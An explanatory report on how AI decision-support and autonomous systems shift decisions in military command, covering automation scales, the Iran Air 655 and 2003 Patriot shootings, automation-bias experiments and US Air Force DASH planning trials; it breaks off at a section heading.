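# AI in Military Command: How Decisions Move Between Commanders and Machines, and How Machines Model an Opponent

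## Levels of command and degrees of automation

Command and control is the military term for the authority, people and systems through which a commander directs forces. Computers have been part of it for decades. Air-defence crews, for example, have long relied on software to detect objects in the sky. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly systems that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, to find targets, draft plans, rank options and simulate an opponent's moves. They use it, or plan to, at every level from small units at the front to the staffs that advise national leaders. A human still gives the order in most of these uses. How much that human actually decides depends on what the machine did beforehand and on whether the human has the time and information to find its mistakes.

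### Three levels of command and the work of a staff

Military writers usually divide war into three levels. At the strategic level, a national leadership decides whether to fight and for what ends, such as whether to go to war over the invasion of an ally. At the operational level, the commander of a whole theatre plans the campaigns that serve those ends, and might choose between landing troops behind the invader and pushing forward from the border. At the tactical level, units fight battles and single engagements, and a battalion commander might decide whether to fire artillery at a column of vehicles on a road. The US Army's manual *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) lists four levels because it divides strategy into a national and a theatre level.

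The levels of command work on different timescales. According to the US Army, corps and divisions fight battles over days or months, while brigades and smaller units fight engagements that usually last minutes or hours. The levels overlap, though, and some commanders work at more than one. A US theatre commander, for example, both forms the strategy for a region and designs the campaign. Events at one level can also affect another, as when a shell hits a hospital, which is a tactical event but may cause a government to lose its allies.

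Above the smallest units, commanders have a staff. The US Army's *FM 101-5* (1997), a staff manual since replaced, lists the staff's duties as advising and informing the commander, keeping estimates of the situation up to date, making recommendations, preparing plans and orders, and monitoring how units carry them out. For larger decisions, US Army staffs follow a seven-step procedure called the military decision-making process. They receive the mission, analyse it, and develop several courses of action, which are detailed options for carrying it out. They play each option through against the enemy's likely responses, compare the options, bring them to the commander for a choice, and write the orders. In a handbook on the procedure, the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that mistakes in the early steps cause more and more trouble as planning goes on. Once the fighting starts, the commander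 and staff continue to revise the plan through fragmentary orders, which change an order already in force.

The commander's formal choice comes near the end of a process in which other people have already made many smaller choices, such as which reports to trust and which options to work out in full. For example, a commander may be shown three courses of action and never see a fourth that a major dropped two days earlier. Software that does staff work makes some of these smaller choices, even when the commander keeps the right to decide.

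### Boyd's cycle

John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel, gave the best-known account of how people make decisions against an opponent who is also making them. They observe, orient, decide and act, then observe the result, in a cycle usually called the OODA loop. They observe by taking in information and orient by making sense of it. The decision is in effect a hypothesis about what will work, and the action tests it. Boyd's *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a briefing whose last printed version dates from May 1987, equates this loop with the command-and-control process. The aim is to operate inside the adversary's loop, so that the adversary cannot cope with events as they unfold.

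Much of the military interest in AI comes from calculations about speed. Suppose an artillery battery moves every ten minutes, and its enemy needs fifteen minutes to spot it, identify it, choose a weapon and fire. The enemy's shells will always land on empty ground. If software cuts the fifteen minutes to five, the battery has to move more often to avoid being hit.

Boyd called orientation the most important part of the OODA loop, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Orientation draws on previous experience, culture and unfolding circumstances. An article from INFORMS (2010), the American society for operations research, describes "the shorter OODA loop always wins" as a common over-simplification of his work. In the full diagram, printed in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, feedback runs back to observation from the later stages, and lines marked "implicit guidance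 and control" run out from orientation, so that practised people can act without an explicit decision.

Boyd also rejected the idea that equipment would fix command. After failures such as the evacuation of Saigon and Desert One, the abandoned 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, he complained that the institutional answer was always more sensors, computers and satellites, all tied into one giant system. He wanted commanders and subordinates to share enough experience that subordinates could use their own initiative and still serve the commander's intent. His objection applies to AI with little change. If a system speeds up observation but supplies a false picture, its owner moves through the loop faster with a worse orientation, and the five-minute strike may hit a wooden decoy.

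### Four functions and ten degrees

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. This divides a machine's work into stages, roughly as Boyd's cycle does for people. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so whether a system is autonomous has to be answered separately for each one.

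Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-level scale for the function of choosing. At level 1 the machine gives no help. At level 2 it offers all the alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the machine acts. At levels 7 to 9 the machine acts first. It then always informs the human at level 7, does so only if asked at level 8, and does so only if its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

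The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal because if the operator is distracted, overloaded or dead, a level 5 machine does nothing, while a level 6 machine fires.

An artillery strike on vehicles shows how far each function can vary.

| Function | By hand | Partly automated | Highly automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | An observer watches a road through binoculars | A drone sends video to the observer | Software steers drones and satellites towards likely areas |
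| Analysing it | An intelligence officer identifies the vehicles and looks for civilians nearby | Software marks vehicles in the video and the officer identifies them | Software identifies each vehicle, attaches a confidence figure and predicts its route |
| Choosing | The commander picks the target, the weapon and the moment | Software ranks the targets and pairs them with guns; the commander picks | Software picks one target and one gun, and fires unless the commander vetoes |
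| Acting | The crew works out the aim, loads and fires | A computer works out the aim; the crew loads and fires | The gun aims, loads and fires on a digital order |

An army can combine the columns in any way. It might heavily automate the first two functions and leave the last two to people. It could then truthfully say that humans chose the target and fired the gun, but if the software mistook a tractor for a rocket launcher, those humans acted on its error. When a machine handles the early functions, the people who handle the later ones need some way to check its output.

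The line between analysing and choosing also shifts easily. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, illustrates this in its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. An older tool might classify a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A newer one might report 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and recommend striking it with long-range artillery as the best course of action. Even if the 85% figure is accurate, about 15 in every 100 such identifications are wrong. The figure also stays accurate only while the battlefield resembles the software's training data, and enemies work hard to make it differ.

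Software can show a commander two predictions to the same number of decimal places even when one deserves more trust than the other. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws, such as the flight of a shell, from predictions about people, such as what the enemy will do. Predictions about people carry uncertainty that no amount of data can remove, and there is little good data on human behaviour in combat.

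### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Most of the software in the table's middle column is decision-support software, which gives a person analysis, predictions or recommendations and leaves the formal decision to that person. The ICRC (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages one or more targets without further human intervention after someone activates it.

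Older decision-support systems follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, a result an officer can check by hand. A machine-learning system builds its own rules from examples, so its outputs are harder to explain and it can fail in ways that no tester foresaw. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the word "support" only because it is in common use. They distrust it because it assumes that the tool helps, while in many instances such tools seem to weaken the human's part in the decision.

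International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to both kinds of system. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take all feasible precautions, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC stressed that these duties fall on the humans who use a system, never on the system itself.

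With a decision-support system, a person can still judge the particular target shortly before the attack, and the legal question is whether they actually did. The ICRC thinks that an attacker who relies only on one system's output is unlikely to meet the duty to weigh all available information. Nobody judges the particular target after an autonomous weapon is activated, so the person who activates it has to judge in advance, for a type of target, an area and a period of time. The legal question is then what that person could foresee. The ICRC wants new binding rules that prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. For decision-support systems, it asks for design and procedures that give people time to deliberate and a second source to check the output against.

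The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2025), found that autonomous weapons and decision support systems both affect the human role in targeting but differ in their scope of use. An autonomous weapon operates at the far end of the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target through checking and approving it to striking it and assessing the result. Armed forces can use decision support in any of those steps, and in logistics or campaign planning, so one faulty map layer can mislead every unit that relies on it.

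In practice, there can be little difference between a decision-support system and one that makes the decision itself. Holland Michel describes systems that merge several analyses, each of which a person once worked on, into a single output. The user then has only to judge whether to rely on the system and to approve or reject its plan. An officer with twenty seconds and no other source of information adds little to what the machine has done, even though it is still formally a decision-support system.

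A human is commonly said to be "in the loop" if they must approve each action, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. On the ten-level scale, level 5 is the clearest case of a human in the loop, and level 6 is the clearest case of a human on the loop. *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence* (Vestner, 2021) summarises a 2012 US Defense Department directive that draws similar lines between semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapon systems.

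Neither phrase indicates how well the human checks the machine's output. A reviewer may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to doubt. Air-defence crews have shown this bias with fatal results, and the ICRC notes that the danger grows when the output fits what the user already expected. If software misidentifies ten vehicles in every hundred and the reviewing officer catches eight of those errors, two wrong strikes go ahead. If hurry or a long run of correct answers leads the officer to catch only three, seven go ahead, even though the software is no less accurate and a human is still in the loop.

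### Five ways a decision can move

Introducing AI may change who in an armed force decides to fire, or when they decide, even if no one rewrites the rules on who commands. The decision can move in five ways, all of which the artillery strike can illustrate.

Decisions can move up the chain of command. Once drone video and a shared digital map reach a general's headquarters, the general can choose targets that a battalion commander used to choose. Headquarters has lawyers, a wider view of the campaign and more sources to compare, but it lacks the local knowledge of an officer who drove through the area yesterday. Boyd cited the tight control that British commanders kept at the Somme in 1916 as a warning.

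It can also move down. Holland Michel found a trend towards decision support "at the edge", that is, in tactical units. A captain with a tablet can do analysis that once took a division's intelligence staff, and can strike before the target drives away. This suits mission command, in which superiors state the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. The captain also has fewer people to consult and less time to do so.

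Third, the decision moves from the commander to the software's designers and the people who set its thresholds. Someone has to set the confidence at which the software lists a vehicle as a target. If that threshold drops from 90% to 70%, the list grows, although no one has learned anything new about the enemy. Commanders used to decide how much confidence was enough, but now an engineer or a staff officer may have decided it months earlier in the software's settings. Every decision-support system also relies on assumptions about the meaning of things it can measure, such as a shape or a pattern of movement. In machine learning, as the ICRC points out, the system may have derived those assumptions from data without anyone writing them down. The commander may then be unaware of an assumption and so unable to question it.

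A commander can make the decision before the moment of action. For example, a commander might authorise fire at seven in the morning against any rocket launcher in a certain valley until noon. If the gun fires at eleven, the human decision is four hours old. Such decisions can be better because people make them without time pressure. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context for using these systems, and Vestner sees military doctrine as the place to set limits for a whole force. But at seven the commander may not know that refugees will enter the valley at ten. Work done in advance also shapes the decisions people make on the spot. In *Deciding under algorithms*, the legal researcher Yéelen Marie Geairon (2026) argues that decision-support systems do not change the law on attacks, but they structure in advance what decision-makers can anticipate, compare and justify.

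Finally, a commander who used to compare three courses of action can end up only approving a single recommendation. The ICRC calls the danger a human "rubber stamp". This change is the hardest of the five to detect from outside, because the same person holds the same authority and signs the same order. Evidence has to come from details such as how long reviewers take, how often they refuse, and whether they look at anything besides the machine's output.

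One strike can involve several of these movements. An engineer lowers a threshold, and a launcher that was below it appears on the list. The list goes to a captain at the front, who approves the strike in ten seconds. Nadibaidze and colleagues speak of "distributed agency" between humans and machines. The log will record one human decision, the captain's, although the engineer's change put the launcher on the list.

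## Patriot and Aegis: supervising air-defence systems that act in seconds

Since the 1980s, air-defence crews have supervised machines that can pick a target and fire at it. The two main US systems are the Navy's Aegis, carried on warships, and the Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile battery. Both use radar to find and track objects in the air, and guide missiles to those that a person or the machine has judged hostile. Crews of both systems have made fatal mistakes. In 1988 an Aegis crew misread correct data, and in 2003 a Patriot crew accepted the system's wrong classification.

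### What the modes leave to the crew

A track is an object that the radar follows. To classify it as friendly, unknown or hostile, the crew or the software uses its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. The query is a radio signal, which the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Airliners reply in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use. Modes II and IV are military, and Mode IV is encrypted. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly transponder may be broken or switched off.

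Crews can hand over these tasks one by one. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown's CSET, compares the modes of the two systems. In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a set of rules that the crew switches on beforehand.

| Aegis | Patriot | What the crew still does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Weighs the evidence and labels each track |
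| Identification doctrines | Automatic identification mode | Checks labels that the software has assigned |
| Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode | Decides whether to fire at tracks the software has marked as threats |
| Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | Watches, and can halt an engagement |

The third row roughly matches level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, where the system acts only if the human approves. The last row matches level 6, where the system acts unless the human vetoes it.

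The time available depends on the target. An airliner flying towards a ship covers five or six nautical miles a minute, which gives the crew several minutes from first detection. A ballistic missile that appears 90 kilometres away and travels at 1.5 kilometres a second would arrive in one minute, and the interceptor needs part of that minute to reach it. A mode that suits the missile may therefore be far too fast for the aircraft.

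### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. It was a scheduled flight to Dubai, leaving 27 minutes late. The sequence below follows the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

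| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:49–06:50 | about 40 | The ship starts radio warnings; a military IFF code appears for a moment, and the crew hears a report of an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | Captain Will Rogers tells his superiors that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | Rogers holds fire; the aircraft climbs through 10,000 feet |
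| 06:53 | 16–15 | The last warning goes out; a petty officer then starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | about 9 | Rogers fires two missiles, which hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet |

All 290 people on board died. Slightly over seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible air threat for about four of those minutes, and he made the decision in less than a minute.

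The crew made two main errors. The first was to label the Airbus an F-14. The IFF operator had to set the distance from which the equipment accepted replies, and this setting did not follow the track as it moved. The operator had set it to the Bandar Abbas area. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far, so the reply it picked up probably came from a military aircraft at the airport. That code appeared only once, while the Airbus sent its Mode III code throughout. One officer suggested that the track might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre disputed the label.

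The second error is harder to explain. The petty officer who kept the air picture reported that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, though his own console showed a steady climb. By the end he was shouting. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed on the report without looking at the same readout, which was directly in front of him. Rogers was mostly following the gunboats, on a large screen that could not show altitude in real time. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure that an attack has begun may reject data that do not fit.

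Recent experience made an attack seem likely. In the month before, US ships in the region had challenged 150 contacts by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. Airliners were far more common in the area than those challenges suggested, with at least 1,775 commercial flights passing through Oman's control centre in a single week that July.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it decided the outcome. He reasoned that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, that this one had not answered the warnings, and that without the F-14 label it would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". If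 Crist was right, a better display might have saved the airliner, but on Crowe's view the remedy had to come earlier, for instance through better contact with civilian air traffic. The inquiry found that the ships' standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed, so an airline pilot who heard one might not have known it was for him.

Crowe asked for displays that separate vital information from the rest and show whether a track is climbing or descending. Crist proposed a programme to test how stress affects crews. The inquiry also called for a stronger role for the officer who coordinates air defence, because an inexperienced man had held that post on the day and a double check had been lost. The Navy disciplined nobody, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans for modified displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators.

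Writers on automation often cite the case as one of people rejecting a machine that was right. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, but the Department of Defense record contradicts this. Crowe noted that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that no sensor had clearly ruled out an F-14. Aegis supplied a correct altitude and a correct code, which the crew had to interpret. Their mistake was therefore in reading a number, since Aegis had made no identification for them to overrule.

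### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On 23 March 2003, a battery's software classified a British Tornado returning from a strike mission as an anti-radiation missile. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system did not correct the mistake, and the battery fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) reports that the inquiry found faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment. In April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

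In a third incident, which killed nobody, a battery wrongly tracked another American fighter and the pilot responded by bombing the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found three shortfalls behind these incidents. Mode IV IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Air-defence systems shared little information, so a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own headquarters. Batteries also operated largely automatically, in a way designed for heavy missile attacks, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. But the actual attacks were light, and in 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

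Those figures make even a very accurate classifier dangerous. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose there were one million observations and the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 100,000. It would raise ten false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that fired at every alarm would be wrong more often than right. In a heavy barrage of 900 enemy missiles, about 99% of the same software's alarms would be correct.

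Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita found that in some of these incidents Patriot was in semiautomatic mode, which required human approval to engage, and an operator confirmed the wrong track. This approval was a weak check because the operators had no independent picture of the sky and were not used to doubting the one on the screen. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the Tornado shooting, though other systems might have prevented it if they had worked.

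The board rated Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles did any damage. But it recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing Mode IV and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. It was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the known IFF fault.

Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes this kind of neglect to the people who develop military software being cut off from the people who use it. Ding applies this explanation to the Vincennes, the 2003 shootings and an earlier Patriot failure, in which the system tracked less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about that fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer so long without restarting it. Even an alert operator can do little about a fault of this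 kind.

### Two services, two habits of trust

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are similar systems, but the two services taught their people to treat them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode because ballistic missiles leave very little time to respond. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave little practice in judgement. The result, in words that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote, was a bias towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

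On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Distrust of the machine does not always make a crew slower to fire. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the IFF equipment may malfunction and advises sending aircraft to look at a doubtful contact, but it also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy.

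Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that each service built in its own bias and that neither approach prevents every error. Their comparison is persuasive about how organisations shape their operators, but it cannot show which approach kills fewer people by mistake, because it compares one accident at sea with a few weeks of war on land, and the targets and time available differed between the two.

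### Experiments on who follows the machine

Experiments can isolate causes that accident reports cannot. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), later published in *International Studies Quarterly*, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten real rounds, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

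After each answer, most participants received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They also scored each participant's background in AI from quiz questions, experience and general familiarity.

People with the least AI background had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% as background increased, then dropped to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, in which people come to trust AI when they know a little about it and learn its limits as they know more. Self-confidence also mattered. Participants who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more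 than 25% for those who got none right.

Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often correct. The high end of the curve is based on few people, because three quarters of the answers came from participants who scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1. AI knowledge was also not randomly assigned, so people who have it may differ in other ways.

In May 2025 researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The paper describes the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In the easier rounds, which a careful look could settle, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials,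 against 9% for the civilians. Those rates include trials in which the AI's advice was good, about half the total. When the advice was wrong, a cadet had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, and a civilian 18.2%.

The two groups did not differ in algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency of rejecting a machine's good advice. The study puts it at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Those figures are probably too high, because the study seems to include trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, about 524 trials would be expected to have AI advice of any kind, close to the 516 that the study counts.

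It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They had more AI background than the civilians, but background did not significantly predict errors once the researchers compared similar participants. Military training is a plausible cause, and so is selection. The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, little better than chance. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The experiment did not reproduce combat conditions such as a gunboat battle, and it could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

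### Training, confidence labels and delay

Training has the most evidence behind it of the usual remedies, though much depends on what it teaches. The Vincennes had the highest readiness ratings when it deployed, and its crew had completed three exercises on the rules for opening fire. Patriot crews' training taught them to trust the software. The West Point result suggests that officers can learn to resist bad advice, but not that they will do so when exhausted and under attack. CSET recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of whole units. Unit certification would matter on a ship like the Vincennes, where the weak point was that reports passed from one person to the next unchecked.

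The evidence for displays of confidence is weaker. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested, while the label made almost no difference to comparable civilians. In the experiment, the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to accuracy, though Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin interpret their response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on a real label is useful if the label is accurate, but will mislead cadets if it is out of date or based on tests against a different enemy. A high accuracy rate can also make people less vigilant. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which the West Point study cites, found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

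A display that prompts the crew to verify the system's output independently looks more promising, and the West Point study cites research in which the best designs did this. On the Vincennes, the prompt could have been as simple as an arrow on the large screen showing whether the aircraft was climbing. A similar arrow would not have helped the Patriot crews, because they needed information from outside their own battery.

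Neither experiment tested a forced delay, but the Vincennes incident was an unplanned trial of the idea. Captain Rogers chose not to fire at 20 miles and waited about two more minutes. During that time the consoles still showed the correct altitude, but nobody advising him read it, and he received a false report that the aircraft was descending. A delay helps only if someone uses it to check a source that could show the first judgement to be wrong. Against a ballistic missile, even a 30-second delay may be too long. Planning software such as the Maven Smart System, which has cut hours or days of work to minutes, leaves far more time for a pause.

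Patriot crews could also gain time by settling some questions before the radar detects anything. If safe corridors tell them where friendly aircraft will fly, they have less to work out in the last minute. Commanders can match the mode to the threat, using automatic engagement when they expect a barrage and manual identification when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

### Patriot and the Autonomous Warfare Command

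The Pentagon is creating an organisation that could apply such lessons well beyond air defence. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It is meant to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services and is due to start work late in 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Two months after the proposal, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for defining the command in more detail (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

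The calls to learn from Patriot come from outside analysts and journalists, so they do not show what the planners have adopted. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued years before the proposal that Patriot held lessons for later autonomous weapons. CNAS (2017) attributed the shootings to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Tucker (2026), in *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*, urges the new command directly to learn from Patriot and notes that it is not starting from scratch.

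Given the Defense Science Board's findings, the planners would have to test a weapon's classifier against the friendly and civilian traffic it will meet, as well as against the enemy, and retest it when that mix changes. They would also have to decide who may change a default mode during a campaign. In 2003 the Army kept Patriot in a default mode suited to a war of missile barrages while 41,000 friendly sorties passed overhead. A command that sets defaults for several services could repeat that mismatch in all of them at once.

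## The US Air Force DASH experiments: machines that draft battle plans

In 2025, the US Air Force began testing AI planning software in experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each one, teams of programmers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building AI tools for air battle managers, who try them out in a simulated battle. Patriot and Aegis crews judge a few radar tracks at a time, but an officer using this planning software has to work out which of hundreds of options are any good.

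### The battle manager's job

An air battle manager directs aircraft during a fight, from a ground control centre or a radar aircraft. When a request comes in to strike a target, refuel a fighter or investigate a signal, the battle manager finds the forces to do it. Captain Steven Mohan, who took part in the second sprint, told DefenseScoop that one strike may need weapons on two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). The battle manager must also consider the weather and the risk to civilians.

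An Air Force model splits command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) explains that each decision feeds the next. The 2025 sprints covered three of the 13 decisions, one at a time, and the May 2026 sprint, called MASH, combined them.

| Sprint | Decision tested | Reported speed | Reported validity |
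|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What can be done about an object, such as striking or resupplying it | Seven times faster with AI | Errors on a par with humans' |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon or other system suits a target | Under ten seconds | On a par with humans; 70% for one vendor |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Which set of actions and supporting forces to use | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for humans | 97% for the best software, 48% for humans |
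| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, according to one officer | Not given |
| DASH, July 2026 | Actions against targets, and courses of action | Not given | Not given |

In the first sprint, a mixed American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. They produced three times as many valid solutions with AI, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the run with AI came second.

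### Ten plans in eight seconds

For DASH 2, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote software that matches weapons to targets. When a request arrived, the software ranked the suitable systems, often with reasons. The Air Force's press release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that the software answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two vendors' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Henley wrote that the software was as accurate as humans, and that in one case a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

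A few days later Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, gave reporters a less enthusiastic account. He said the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds while human staff produced three in 16 minutes, but some of the software's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that the mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target under cloud. He blamed the two-week deadline, which left the programmers no time to build in checks.

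Henley and Claude can both be right, because software that errs as often as people do will still produce far more bad plans if it produces far more plans. If a human team writes 200 options and 30% are unworkable, there are 60 bad options to find. If software writes 30 times as many options at the same error rate, 1,800 of the 6,000 are bad.

The speed figures are harder to reconcile. Breaking Defense calculated from Claude's numbers that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team leads the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. The lower figure would make sense if it included the time people took to read the list and choose, but Ohlund did not break it down. That combined time matters more to a commander than the eight seconds, because no one can fire until a person has chosen a plan.

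### A best machine against typical humans

In DASH 3, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain drafted whole courses of action, and so did the software. For example, a bomber can approach a target from several directions, and each route carries different risks and needs different tankers, jammers and attacks on air defences. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Ohlund's result that the best software produced plans in under a minute, 97% of them viable and tactically valid. Humans typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard.

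Ohlund gave several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and the humans forgot or misremembered parts of them. The company with the 97% score had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written passages into a form its program could use. Weather, the source of Claude's example in DASH 2, was not fully simulated, so staff announced closed airfields and delays by hand.

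An airman who has never worked with jammers would not normally plan a jamming mission alone, so 48% probably understates what a real headquarters would achieve with its usual specialists and data. The machine's score probably overstates how well it would do in a war, when somebody would have to do the same data preparation with information that changes by the hour.

Henley's article gives no sample sizes. A score of 97% could mean 29 good plans out of 30 or 970 out of 1,000, and the first would be much weaker evidence. The article also doesn't identify the judges. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans, and one of the seven competing software teams was the Air Force's own. Whether a plan is "tactically valid" is partly a matter of opinion, so knowing which plans came from a machine could have influenced the judges.

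Choosing the best program after the test to represent the machines also overstates its reliability, because luck affects the scores. If seven programs each wrote 30 plans and every program was 85% reliable, the highest score would average about 93%. Luck of this size cannot explain a gap between 48% and 97%, and a buyer has good reason to ask how well the best product performed. But the buyer would want to see that product's score on a fresh set of problems, alongside the score of the best human crew. The typical human figure would be more fairly compared with the average of all seven programs.

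Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output to Henley as "about 80% solutions", a good starting point that people still had to finish. This seems slightly at odds with the 97% figure, though Nguyen may have been describing a weaker program or holding the plans to a higher standard than the judges did.

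### Joining the tools in 2026

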